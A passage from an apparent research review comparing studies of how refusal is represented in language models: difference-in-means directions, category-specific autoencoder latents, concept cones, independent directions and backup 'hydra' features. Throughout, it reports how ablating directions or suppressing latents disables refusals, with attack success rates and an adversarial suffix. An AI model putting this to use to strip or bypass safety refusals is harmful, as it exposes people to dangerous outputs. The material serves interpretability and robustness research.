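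Suppressing the common latents produced many more harmful answers in every category. It had a larger effect on each category than suppressing the latents specific to that category, which did very little on its own in Llama. If each harm had its own complete safeguard, suppressing the specific latents should have had the larger effect.

When the team suppressed the specific latents, however, the activity of the common latents fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when they suppressed a much larger random set. The probability of the word that usually opens a refusal also dropped, by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. Yeo and colleagues conclude that the specific latents represent particular harmful concepts, such as violence or drugs, and activate the common latents, which then cause the refusal.

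The method favours this conclusion to some extent, because the team considered only latents that pointed in roughly the same direction as a refusal direction estimated from pooled harmful requests. A safeguard that served one category and pointed in a different direction would have been left out. The team acknowledges that this restriction may not be ideal and that such short lists may omit relevant latents.

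Suppressing a category's whole list had the least effect on adult content and child abuse in both models, a difference that a pooled success rate would have hidden. Yeo and colleagues suggest that this is because these requests are so extreme, but the results are also consistent with an additional safeguard that the lists missed. They plot the category scores without giving the numbers, so the exact size of the difference is hard to state.

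### What is left when the shared part is removed

Adult content also stands out in two studies that used other methods, though not always in the same way. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) estimated two directions for each CatQA category, one for how harmful the model takes a request to be and one for whether it refuses. In Qwen2-7B, the harmfulness direction for hate and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of the other categories, while the average for the refusal directions was 0.89. If these averages were typical of all pairs, ablating the average refusal direction would leave only about 10% of each category's refusal signal along its own direction, compared with about 36% for the harmfulness directions. The overlap among refusal directions is roughly what one would expect, given that a single pooled direction worked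 in the thirteen-model experiment.

The team then asked the model whether requests from the hate category could cause harm, while subtracting harmfulness directions derived from different categories. The model always answered no with the direction for hate or the one for adult content. It answered no 32% of the time with the direction for political campaigning, and 52% with the average of all the categories' directions. The model seems to represent hate and adult content similarly, and an average direction is a poor substitute for the category's own. The figure for political campaigning may be low partly because models rarely treat such requests as harmful.

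In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) isolated what is specific to each category and dealt with much of the comparison problem. They paired every harmful request with a harmless one of nearly the same form, such as a request for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor farm and the same request for tomatoes. They subtracted the part of each category's harm direction that lay along a general harm direction, then added the remainder to the activations for harmless requests in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

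The remainders for hate and adult content made all three models judge many harmless requests to be harmful. If harm were a single signal, the remainders would carry only the topic and would not have this effect. For several other categories, they carried little more than the topic. The 11 categories ranked very similarly across models by their effect on judgements of harm, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.97. Their effect on refusal was less consistent. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hate remainder raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of requests, while the remainder for illegal activity raised them by just 5.1 points but made it refuse 7.1%. The adult content remainder caused the most refusals in the Gemma and Qwen models and ranked fifth in Llama.

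Park and colleagues also found that adding a category's remainder at one layer usually strengthened the general harm signal at later layers more than adding random directions did. In the reverse experiment, Yeo and colleagues had found that suppressing category-specific latents weakened the common ones. Because the two experiments used different methods and partly different models, together they make it more credible that separate harm signals converge on a shared one than either would alone. But adding a signal shows only that it can cause refusal, not that the model would stop refusing requests for adult content without it.

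None of these studies ablated a refusal direction estimated from one kind of harm and measured refusals of the others, which would be a more direct test. Yeo and colleagues came closest when they suppressed latents specific to one category and scored the replies to another, but by design those latents excluded everything that all seven categories share. All the models also have only 2 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the results depend on CatQA, which has no category for chemical or biological weapons. The experiments could therefore have missed a separate safeguard for the most dangerous requests, if these models have one.

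## Eleven kinds of refusal and what happens when one direction is removed

Researchers can test whether two kinds of refusal share a mechanism by estimating a direction from one kind, ablating it, and counting how many refusals of the other kind disappear. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues did this with eleven sets of prompts in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. They also studied harmless requests that chat models decline, for example because the model can't listen to an audio file or because the user forgot to attach the text they wanted summarized. If the same mechanism produced these refusals too, the "refusal direction" would be a general signal for not answering rather than a safeguard against harm.

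### Eleven sets of prompts, two groups of directions

Seven of the sets contain requests that a safety policy would cover. Four come from SORRY-Bench and cover hate speech, help with crimes, potentially inappropriate topics, and unqualified professional advice. The other three are general collections of harmful requests from WildGuardMix, CoCoNot and XSTest. The remaining four sets, all from CoCoNot, contain requests that a model can't properly fulfil. Some leave out necessary information, some have no definite answer, some need abilities the model lacks, and some treat the model as a person with a body and a past.

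For each set, the team estimated a direction by difference-in-means, using 32 of these prompts and 32 harmless ones. When they repeated this in Gemma with fresh samples from the same set, the new directions had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97 with one another. The similarity between directions from different sets was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so sampling error can't account for the differences between sets.

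The directions also fell into two groups, those from the seven safety sets and those from the other four. The published similarities average 0.71 within the safety group, 0.64 within the other group and 0.42 between the two. The highest similarity was 0.92, between hate speech and crime, and the lowest was −0.06, between XSTest and requests with missing information. In Gemma, the directions for refusing harm therefore seem to differ less from one another than from the directions for being unable to help.

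Some of the distance could come from subject matter, since the sets don't cover the same topics equally. To check this, the team rewrote prompts to invite a different kind of refusal while keeping the topic the same, then estimated new directions and added them to Gemma. When they turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities, the number of refusals that cited a lack of ability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Of the other five rewritings, two had no such effect and three shifted the count by only four to seven replies. Topic probably doesn't explain all of the distance, but only one of the six rewritings gives strong evidence that the directions track the reason for refusing.

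The team calls the XSTest set "over-refusal", although the prompts on its refusing side are the benchmark's unsafe requests. They studied actual over-refusal separately, comparing harmless requests the model refused with harmless requests it answered. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the direction for refused harmful requests, or 0.39 when they estimated the harmful-request direction from XSTest. Mistaken refusals may therefore depend partly on something other than the direction for harmful requests, but the over-refusal direction also varied more from sample to sample.

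### Adding any of the directions

The team added each direction to Gemma's activations while it responded to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The table shows the share of each set of prompts that Gemma refused with seven of the eleven directions, each added at two strengths.

| Source of the direction | Harmful, moderate strength | Harmless, moderate strength | Harmful, highest strength | Harmless, highest strength |
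|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 98% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Hate speech | 98% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Unqualified advice | 98% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Treats the model as a person | 95% | 38% | 100% | 97% |
| Missing information | 92% | 38% | 98% | 88% |
| No determinate answer | 96% | 40% | 99% | 90% |
| Needs abilities the model lacks | 91% | 38% | 99% | 96% |

At the highest strength, all eleven directions made Gemma refuse nearly everything. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob, since refusals of harmful and harmless requests rise together whichever direction they add. At moderate strength, the safety directions made Gemma refuse 56 to 82% of harmless prompts, while the others made it refuse 38 to 40%. The knob comparison therefore fits best when Gemma refuses nearly everything, and the paper's appendix also describes the near-identical results as a limit that the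 directions reach at high strength.

It is harder to say how far the rates rose. The team designed the test set so that an unmodified model would refuse half of each kind of prompt, but the real starting rates seem to have been lower. Gemma refused 20 to 29% of the harmless prompts under the weakest steering, and Llama refused 26% of them with no steering.

The weaker cases all involve the non-safety sets. In results from an earlier version of the paper, the direction for missing information made Llama-3.1-8B refuse only 65% of harmful prompts and 70% of harmless ones, even at the highest strength. The same kind of direction is not a useful refusal direction for Qwen. When the team added it to 25 harmful requests that the model normally refuses, 60% of the replies were no longer refusals.

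When the models refused, the direction used often changed the reason they gave. A judge model sorted each steered refusal by that reason. In Gemma, the directions for unsupported requests and for requests that treat the model as a person produced only refusals that cited a lack of ability. Those for advice, inappropriate topics and general harm produced only refusals that cited safety. Depending on the direction, Gemma answered a question about stealing money from an old woman by saying either that it did not understand and needed more context or that an AI can't steal. The direction predicted the reason less consistently in Llama, where safety was the most common reason under the "person" direction, cited in 48% of refusals.

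### Removing one direction at a time

Ablation is the more important test for a shared point of failure. The team pooled prompts from all eleven sets, leaving out any used to estimate a direction, and counted how many refusals flipped, meaning that the model no longer refused after ablation. WildGuard, a trained classifier, judged the replies. On replies where human annotators agreed with each other, WildGuard matched their judgment 96.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. A flipped reply isn't necessarily harmful, so the flip rate is not an attack success rate.

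| Direction removed | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs abilities the model lacks | 3.1% | 14.5% | 0.9% |
| Missing information | 0.0% | 17.6% | 1.3% |
| Hate speech | 0.4% | 19.1% | 6.5% |
| Crime | 14.1% | 39.1% | 48.3% |
| XSTest | 1.3% | 39.8% | 91.8% |
| WildGuardMix, first sample | 1.8% | 14.1% | 12.5% |
| WildGuardMix, second sample | 75.8% | 60.5% | 87.1% |
| Equal sample from all eleven sets, average of five draws | 45.8% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
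| Filtered sample from all eleven sets, average of five draws | 78.9% | 65.5% | 51.4% |

In Gemma, no direction from a single set flipped more than 14.1% of refusals, and most flipped almost none. The paper treats this as strong evidence that refusal involves several directions. The low figures are better evidence that these directions are poor estimates of whatever controls refusal than that each kind of harm has its own control. For example, removing the hate-speech direction flipped only one of 227 refusals. The pool includes hate-speech requests, so Gemma must have kept refusing nearly all of those too, which means this direction can't be the safeguard against hate speech.

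Llama's figures probably overstate the effect. According to the paper, the pool contains only requests that each model refused before ablation, which leaves 203 for Llama. But the detailed results for Llama use 256 requests that a small Qwen model had refused, so at least 53 of them (21%) must be requests that Llama did not refuse even before ablation. Most of the single-set directions flipped less than 23%, so their true effect may be close to zero.

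Single-set directions transferred best in Qwen. The XSTest direction flipped 91.8% of the model's refusals in the detailed results, though the paper's summary table gives 73.5%. The crime direction flipped nearly half of the model's refusals and 57.0% of those in the safety sets, far more than crime requests alone could account for. The studies of CatQA lacked this more direct test, and its results in Qwen suggest that refusals of different kinds of harm depend on something shared.

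The summary table also lists 81.1% for Gemma, 69.5% for Llama and 87.1% for Qwen as the share of refusals flipped by one direction estimated from all eleven sets. In the detailed results, these figures belong to other directions. Qwen's figure comes from the second WildGuardMix sample, which is drawn from a single dataset. The figures for Gemma and Llama are the best of five draws of the filtered sample, whose averages appear in the last row above. When the team took the same number of prompts from every set, the average was below 50% in all three models.

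A single direction can therefore disable most refusals in each model, as Arditi and colleagues found, but its effectiveness doesn't seem to come from the breadth of the prompts used to find it. Two samples of 32 harmful prompts from WildGuardMix gave directions that flipped 1.8% and 75.8% of Gemma's refusals. The team chose and filtered the harmful prompts differently for each sample, and compared them with different harmless prompts. Even with a fixed method, directions found with the five equal samples from all eleven sets flipped between 16.8% and 63.8% of Qwen's refusals.

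The method may also have disadvantaged the single-set directions. Arditi and colleagues compared many candidate directions and kept the one whose ablation reduced refusal most, while this team estimated all the directions for a model at one fixed layer and token. A low figure might therefore have been higher if the team had searched for a better estimate from the same prompts.

### How much a partly overlapping direction removes

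The cosine similarities offer one possible explanation for the weak effect of single-set directions. Take an idealised case with two directions of length 1 and cosine similarity c. Ablating one of them leaves a vector from the other whose length is

√(1 − c²)

With c = 0.5, this is about 0.87. The second direction keeps 87% of its length, so ablation has removed rather little of it.

Averaging several directions helps. Suppose there are eleven directions of length 1 and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5. The dot product of any one of them with the sum of all eleven is 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6. The squared length of the sum is 11 × 6 = 66. The cosine similarity between each direction and the average is therefore

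6 / √66 ≈ 0.74

Ablating the average leaves √(1 − 36/66), or about 67%, of each direction's length. The remainder points partly away from the original direction, so 45% of the signal survives when measured along that direction. This is the same measure used earlier for a model with ten category directions.

These calculations describe idealised vectors, and the length that remains after ablation doesn't predict whether a model will refuse. In Gemma, for example, the hate-speech and crime directions have a cosine similarity of 0.917, so ablating either one leaves only about 40% of the other's length. Yet ablating the hate-speech direction flipped 0.4% of refusals, while ablating the crime direction flipped 14.1%.

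The effect of ablating a direction depends on which part of the signal the later layers use. Suppose a harmful request adds (0.6, 0.8, 0) to an activation, and later layers decide whether to refuse based only on the first number. The second number might record the topic of the request. Ablating the direction (0, 1, 0) removes the larger component and leaves 60% of the signal's length, but the model refuses as before. Ablating (1, 0, 0) leaves 80% of the length, but the model stops refusing.

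If refusal also has a threshold, the effects of ablating two nearly parallel directions could fall on opposite sides of it, so that only one of the ablations ends the refusals.

### Why removing "the safety direction" seemed to work

Further results appear to contradict the common pool. Joad and colleagues ablated a single "safety-derived" direction and tested each model on eleven sets of requests, each with 47 that Gemma normally refuses and 47 that it normally answers. Gemma then refused an average of 5% of the requests in the seven safety sets, and none of those about crime, hate speech or inappropriate topics. It still refused an average of 42% in the other four sets. The corresponding averages were 16% and 35% for Llama, and 6% and 30% for Qwen.

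The paper does not name the direction used in the separate tests. It is very unlikely to have been the first WildGuardMix direction, the obvious candidate for a general safety direction, because on the common pool that direction flipped only 2.5% of Gemma's safety refusals and none of the others. The direction from the second WildGuardMix sample flipped 95.7% of safety refusals and 25.0% of the others, which matches the separate tests much better. The two sets of results are compatible if the separate tests used that direction or a similar one.

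An earlier version of the paper described the same Gemma figures as the effect of eleven different directions on a single test set. The revised description is more plausible because one of the printed accuracies, 0.723, could come from 68 correct responses out of 94 but not from any whole number of correct responses out of 200.

The selection of prompts also affects how to interpret the separate tests. The team chose requests based on Gemma's behaviour and reused them for Llama and Qwen. A 5% refusal rate after ablation therefore means that ablation removed 95% of Gemma's refusals, but Llama and Qwen may not have refused some of the requests even before ablation. The difference between the two groups of sets is safest to interpret in Gemma, where it also appears in the common pool. Even the best of the filtered directions flipped 96.9% of Gemma's safety refusals but only 40.6% of the others.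 Removing a single direction can thus nearly eliminate refusals across several kinds of harm while leaving many refusals made for other reasons.

### A shared core with specific latents

Sparse autoencoders offer an explanation for why the directions differ so much yet all cause refusal. At each of three layers in Gemma, the team ranked 16,384 latents by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000 for each of the eleven sets. At each layer, between 878 and 893 latents appeared on all eleven lists, and the team calls these a shared core of refusal features. The remaining latents appeared on only some of the lists and may represent a topic or a style of refusing.

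On this account, each refusal direction is a different mixture of the core and some specific latents. Adding any of these directions strengthens part of the core, which is enough to trigger a refusal, while the specific latents influence the wording. Ablating a direction removes only the component along that direction, so much of the core can remain. This would explain why almost any direction can cause refusal when added, but few prevent it when ablated. The team also added the average of ten highly ranked latents from each set, which raised Gemma's refusals of harmful prompts to between 71% and 100%. The direction for unsupported requests had the weakest effect.

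The overlap between the lists is less impressive than it looks. Each list has 1,000 latents, but only about 91 are active at once in the autoencoder that *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* used for a middle layer of the same model. Many latents far down the lists may distinguish the prompts only slightly. Most of the sets also took their harmless prompts from the same collection, which could make the lists more alike. The latents' labels are uncertain too. GPT-4 wrote them after seeing the prompts that activated each latent most, and it gave one latent three different descriptions depending on the set: missing input, malware and doxxing, and transcription of attached media.

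Some kinds of refusal also had many more unique latents than others. In the deepest of the three layers, 106 latents appeared only on the list for missing information and 73 only on the list for unsupported requests, compared with 6 for hate speech and 8 for crime. This agrees with the grouping of the directions, since more of the autoencoder's latents are specific to being unable to help than to refusing any one kind of harm. The CoCoNot safety set is an exception, with 91 unique latents.

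Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, used much more closely matched prompts to test whether the directions for knowledge-based and safety-based refusals have a shared part. They wrote 213 groups of four prompts. A group might include a request for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist and a request for that of a real person whose privacy the model should protect, each paired with an answerable prompt in nearly the same words. They compared the two directions in three models and in versions of those models that they had trained further to refuse on both grounds.

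At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, much higher than the average of 0.42 between the two groups in Gemma. Matching the prompts probably removed differences unrelated to refusal. The similarity may also be high because many of the unanswerable prompts concern sensitive topics such as personal data or cybersecurity, so a model might also represent them as somewhat risky.

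Son and colleagues split each direction into a common part with a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and a specific part with a length of 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths follow from the cosine similarities, so they are not additional evidence. For two directions of length 1 with cosine similarity c, the common part has length √((1 + c)/2) and the specific part has length √((1 − c)/2). The common part makes up about 85 to 90% of each direction's squared length.

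Son and colleagues trained a probe to recognise safety refusals, and it correctly classified 80 to 86% of the prompts about missing knowledge. A probe trained on missing knowledge correctly classified only 58 to 63% of the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. They conclude that safety refusals depend more heavily on the shared part. The second probe may instead have learned an easier clue, such as whether a name was invented, which wouldn't help it classify safety prompts.

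Son and colleagues also found that the part specific to missing knowledge became pronounced only in the last layers. In one model, the common direction raised the probability of words such as "sorry" and lowered that of "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separated words such as "illegal" and "privacy" from words about what is currently available. Son and colleagues describe the model as first committing to refusing and then specifying the grounds. Adding the directions increased refusals, strongly in Llama and only slightly in Gemma. They did not test whether ablating the common part would stop both kinds of refusal.

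### Removing the features of one type of refusal

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* studied two types of refusal in Gemma-2-9B: refusals of harmful requests and refusals of questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt says. The directions for the two types had a cosine similarity of 0.252. For each type, the researchers switched off the 250 autoencoder latents most associated with it at a middle layer, rather than ablating its direction.

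| Latents switched off | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of questions about the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Associated with harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Associated with questions about the model | 95% | 35% |

Each intervention reduced refusals mainly in its own category, and switching off random latents had no effect. The effects were more selective than in Yeo and colleagues' CatQA experiment, where suppressing category-specific latents had weaker effects than suppressing the latents common to all seven harms. But one category here is a kind of harm and the other is a kind of secrecy, so the result doesn't show that different harms, such as fraud and weapons, have separate safeguards. The experiment also used only about 20 test prompts per category.

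The table counts refusal phrases, which overstates the second effect. A judge model separated formal refusals from deflections, in which Gemma avoids the question without openly declining. Before the intervention, 65% of replies to questions about Gemma were formal refusals and 35% were deflections. Afterwards, 40% were refusals, 50% were deflections and 10% were neither, so switching off these latents mostly changed how Gemma avoided answering. The effect on harmful requests was larger, with 25% of replies neither refusing nor deflecting, but still smaller than the fall from 100% to 55% suggests.

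The researchers then added the harmful-request direction while Gemma answered questions about itself. Gemma still refused more than 80% of them, but its use of words and phrases about danger and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave 1.13 to 2.16. When asked for its safety guidelines, Gemma now replied that it could not provide information that might hurt others. The count includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase reflects more formulaic refusals. The reverse intervention had a much smaller effect, raising words about being a language model from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens.

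This selectivity could come from two separate mechanisms or from two detectors that feed one mechanism later in the model. To test this, the researchers repeated the ablation at an early and a late layer. They favour separate mechanisms because the two sets of latents had their effects at different depths. At the late layer, however, switching off the latents for harmful requests also made Gemma more willing to answer questions about itself, by 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 5 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 1.35, so the effect may be tiny). If the effect is real, the two types of refusal are separate in the middle of the model but share some features near the end, where the latents most associated with harmful requests respond to apologies and warnings rather than to the content of the request.

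## Several directions that each control refusal

Wollschläger and colleagues used optimisation instead of averaging to find out whether a model has more than one refusal direction. They started from a random vector and adjusted it in small steps until it had the effects they wanted. They searched for several directions with a single mixed set of harmful requests, whereas Hawasly and Boughorbel obtained different directions by averaging over different types of refusal. Wollschläger's team used seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters.

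### Choosing a direction by its effects

The search favored vectors that met the team's definition of a refusal direction, meaning that adding the vector causes refusal and ablating it removes refusal without changing replies to harmless requests. The model's weights stayed fixed, so the search could only find directions the model already responded to.

The resulting directions disabled refusal about as well as the difference-in-means baseline. On JailbreakBench, ablating the baseline direction gave attack success rates between 53.1% and 79.7%, depending on the model, and ablating the optimised one gave 53.5% to 80.3%. The two rates differed by no more than 2.3 percentage points in any model.

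The optimised directions had milder side effects. Ablating the baseline direction lowered scores on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, by 3.0 to 8.3 points, compared with 1.8 to 4.4 points for the optimised direction. Part of the TruthfulQA loss in the thirteen-model experiment therefore probably came from things other than refusal that the averaged direction had captured. The rest may have occurred because refusal and caution about false claims partly overlap, or because the search still hadn't found the direction that best isolates refusal.

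### Cones of refusal directions

The team then asked whether whole regions of activation space control refusal. Such a region can be illustrated with two arrows of equal length on a sheet of paper, one pointing east and the other north. Every arrow in the quarter between them is a mixture of the two. If all of these arrows work as refusal directions, the quarter is a two-dimensional concept cone. Arrows with a westward or southward part are excluded because that part would work against refusal when added.

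In general, a cone with N dimensions has N edges b₁, …, b_N, all at right angles to one another, and contains every direction

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N

where no λ is negative and at least one is above zero. With three edges, the cone looks like the corner of a room. The requirement is stricter than finding N separate directions, since every mixture has to work as well.

To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from it at random and ablated each one. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models, but more of the sampled directions had low success rates as the number of dimensions grew. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions became much worse at five dimensions, and the team suggests that this model doesn't support a cone that large.

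In the Qwen 2.5 family, the cones of larger models weakened more slowly. The team tentatively suggests that larger models have more room for perpendicular directions, since the residual stream has 5,120 numbers per token in the 14-billion-parameter version and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one. On its project page, the team writes that cone dimension appears to be related to model size. The evidence for this comes from four sizes of one model family.

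A cone can also arise from a single mechanism. Suppose later layers respond to only one direction w, and the model refuses when the signal along w is above a threshold. If a harmful request produces a signal that lies entirely along w, ablating another direction r at an angle θ to w removes a share cos²θ of it. In a cone with w exactly in the middle, ablating any one of the N edges removes 1/N of the signal, which is 50% in two dimensions and 20% in five. If losing 20% of the signal were enough to stop the model from refusing, all five edges would count as refusal directions.

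This simple model also predicts that larger cones will be weaker and that their edges will fail first, and the team observed both. The cones therefore show that many directions can switch refusal off, but not whether those directions belong to different mechanisms.

### When perpendicular directions affect each other

Removing one of two perpendicular directions from an activation leaves the component along the other unchanged at the point of the intervention. That component can still change in later layers, which compute new values from what remains.

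Suppose an activation is (2, 1), and a later layer adds 1.5 times the first number to the second, giving (2, 4). If an experimenter sets the first number to zero before that layer, the activation stays at (0, 1). The second number is then 1 instead of 4, although the experimenter did not change it directly.

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction, then ran the model on 128 harmful instructions and measured how strongly each direction was present at every layer. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

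The team therefore defined a stricter condition, which they call representational independence. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x after ablating μ, λ)

cos(x, μ) = cos(x after ablating λ, μ)

Here x is the activation at that layer, and its cosine similarity with a direction measures how strongly it expresses that direction. The test requires that ablating one direction leave the expression of the other unchanged at every layer. The two numbers in the example fail this test because removing the first changes the second later on.

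With this condition added to the search, the team found a refusal direction that was almost independent of the difference-in-means direction. They then found several more, each independent of the difference-in-means direction and of all the directions found before it. Ablating any one of them disabled refusal more often than ablating a random vector, but each further direction was less effective. The team suggests this may be because the search becomes harder with every added condition, or because a model has only a limited number of such directions.

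The paper shows most of these success rates only in plots. It reports that an adversarial suffix that suppressed the first independent direction succeeded 36% of the time, which it describes as similar to the rate for ablating that direction. The 36% rate is well below the 53.1% to 79.7% that the difference-in-means directions reached. The suffix also shows that text alone can change how strongly the model expresses the direction, so the search didn't just find a part of activation space that no prompt affects.

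Ablating the independent directions together had a larger effect. In Gemma 2 2B, each added direction raised the success rate, with diminishing returns, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers was no better than ablating one. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal and that several distinct mechanisms produce it.

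### Several switches are not several safeguards

Having several refusal mechanisms makes a model safer if any one of them is enough to cause refusal, because an attacker then has to disable them all. If refusal needs all of them, an attacker can prevent it by disabling any one of them.

Ablation affects the two arrangements differently, and two intermediate arrangements differ as well. The table shows the share of harmful requests that a hypothetical model with two refusal signals would answer.

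| How refusal works | One signal ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs both signals | 100% | 100% |
| Either signal is enough | 0% | 100% |
| Each signal covers half of the harms | 50% | 100% |
| The model adds the signals and refuses above a threshold | 50% | 100% |

For the last case, suppose the threshold is 3. The milder half of the requests produce two signals of 2 each, and the more extreme half produce two signals of 4 each. Ablating one signal leaves a total of 2 for the milder requests, which the model now answers, and 4 for the more extreme ones, which it still refuses.

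The measured results fit neither extreme arrangement. If each independent direction could sustain refusal on its own, ablating one should have had no effect. If refusal needed every direction at full strength, ablating any one should have disabled it completely, and ablating more should have had no further effect.

Further evidence suggests that the directions are not complete backups for one another. The team ablated four or more independent directions in Gemma 2 2B but left the difference-in-means direction in place, having selected the others so that ablating any one of them would barely change its expression. If the difference-in-means direction could sustain refusal by itself, the model should have kept refusing. Instead, it lost at least as many refusals as when the team ablated that direction alone. This evidence is not conclusive, because the team checked independence only for pairs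 of directions, and ablating several at once might still weaken the difference-in-means direction.

The two intermediate arrangements in the table differ in which requests the model answers, although the totals can't distinguish them. If each signal covers different harms, ablating one direction should make the model answer requests about fraud, for example, and ablating another should make it answer requests about weapons. If the model adds the signals up, it should answer the same mild requests whichever direction is ablated.

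In one experiment, the team sampled several directions from the four-dimensional cone in Gemma 2 2B and kept the most effective one for each request. For comparison, they ablated a single optimised direction and kept the best of the same number of randomly varied replies. With few samples, using several directions worked better, so different directions probably succeed on somewhat different requests. With many samples, random variation in the replies mattered more. The team doesn't report whether these differences follow harm categories, so the result can't show that any direction is a safeguard against a particular kind of harm.

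The scoring makes partial success harder to interpret. With 100 requests, a rate such as 78.6% can't be a count of harmful replies, so it must be the judge's average score. A rate of 36% could therefore mean full answers to about a third of the requests or vague, half-useful answers to most of them. The first would suggest that a direction controls some refusals completely, and the second that it weakens many.

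The study's team optimised every direction towards the same target answers and refusals, which they had generated with the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that this may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They also can't rule out that other regions of activation space also control refusal.

The search did not enforce independence in the last tenth of the layers, because this restricted the model's output too much. Two signals could therefore stay separate through most of the model and still converge before it begins its reply. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* reports that switching off the latents for harmful requests at a late layer of Gemma-2-9B shifted the model from refusing in the first person to warning that a request or chemical was dangerous. Late features thus seem to control how the model words a refusal, and several earlier signals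 could share them.

### Redundancy between layers

Many layers of a model carry the refusal signal, which could also make refusal robust. In 2026, a replication of the thirteen-model experiment, posted on an online forum, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by comparing three interventions on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. A reply counted as a success if it contained no refusal phrases. Removing the most effective layer's direction throughout the model gave a success rate of 97%. Removing each layer's own direction from that layer also gave 97%, and doing the same at every layer except the most effective one gave 98%. The author read the few replies counted as refusals after the first two interventions and judged that the model had complied in all of them.

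The author concludes that refusal is redundant across layers because no single layer is necessary. The result shows that an attacker doesn't need to intervene at the most effective layer, but not that refusal persists after ablation, since the model stopped refusing in all three conditions. Each layer passes the residual stream to the next, so ablation at one layer can remove a signal left intact at the previous one. A test for redundancy would remove the signal at one layer and check whether later layers restore it.

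*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports such a test on 64 harmful prompts. Removing the refusal direction at a single layer lowered the average log-odds of refusal from 4.9 to −4.1, which correspond to probabilities of about 99% and 2%. Removing it at every layer lowered the log-odds to −12.6. Later layers may therefore have restored some of the signal after the single-layer removal, but not enough to bring refusal back.

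The same study looked for the connections between components that build up the signal. When the researchers removed the direction but restored the 3,000 highest-ranked connections, out of about 261,000, the model refused 95.3% of requests, compared with 93.8% normally. Disrupting only those connections reduced refusals to 20.3%. About 1% of the connections was nearly enough to sustain refusal, and the rest did not compensate when those were disrupted. The researchers caution that this does not mean all refusal is one-dimensional.

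In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) studied which attention blocks and MLPs write the refusal direction in four models. In each model, they identified a core set of 28 to 48% of the components before a chosen layer. Removing the direction from the output of these components alone had 88 to 101% of the effect of removing it from the residual stream at that layer. Removing it only from the other components had almost no effect in Gemma 2 2B (1.6%) and Phi-4 Mini (3.3%), but a partial effect in Mistral Small 3.2 (17.8%) and Qwen3-4B (34.6%).

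Siu and colleagues interpret the partial effects as a sign that the latter two models encode refusal more redundantly. The signal is more widely spread in these models, but that does not by itself make it redundant. If each set of components in Qwen3-4B could sustain refusal alone, disabling either one should have left refusal intact. Instead, disabling the core removed most of the refusals that the full intervention could remove, and disabling the rest removed some. The model therefore has more places where an intervention can weaken refusal.

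*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) leaves a related ambiguity. It used two methods to select neurons, and editing either set was enough to make a model refuse, though the sets shared only 3 to 6% of their combined neurons. The researchers call this a redundant subspace and connect it with the several directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. The experiment shows that developers could install refusal in a model in many ways, but the model may still have only one of them in place.

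### Features that switch on when others fail

*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of a backup for refusal. It used sparse autoencoders to search for latents whose suppression stops Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B from refusing. In tests on 861 harmful requests, suppressing these latents stopped refusal on 33% of requests in Gemma and 70% in Llama.

Many of these latents, however, were inactive on the requests for which they seemed to matter. Suppressing them still had an effect, even though setting an inactive latent to zero should change nothing. When the team stopped suppressing the inactive latents, the number of successes fell from about 284 to 103 in Gemma and from about 603 to 372 in Llama. The team infers that some latents switch on only after others are suppressed and then keep the refusal going, which researchers call the hydra effect.

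This is the kind of redundancy that matters for safety, because refusal survived the loss of features that normally support it. It is less clear what the backup latents represent. In Llama, 74% of them activated on chat-format tokens, nearly always the beginning-of-text token, and about 31% had labels related to punctuation or programming. Some may just have reacted to the disturbance. When the team forced the backup latents on during harmless requests, Gemma described meditation as harmful and, at higher values, refused to discuss it. Llama did not clearly refuse but sometimes repeated the word "no".

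These backups also offer little protection against directional ablation. The search began with latents roughly aligned with the refusal direction, so ablating that direction weakens both the normal features and their backups. This would explain why both models lose most of their refusals when an experimenter removes one direction, despite having backup features.

### Models that keep refusing after one direction is gone

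Some newer models seem to keep refusing after one direction is ablated. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) compared several ways of finding refusal directions in four Qwen3 models, which reason before they answer, and in the older Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows attack success rates after ablating either the difference-in-means direction or three or five directions found with the paper's own method.

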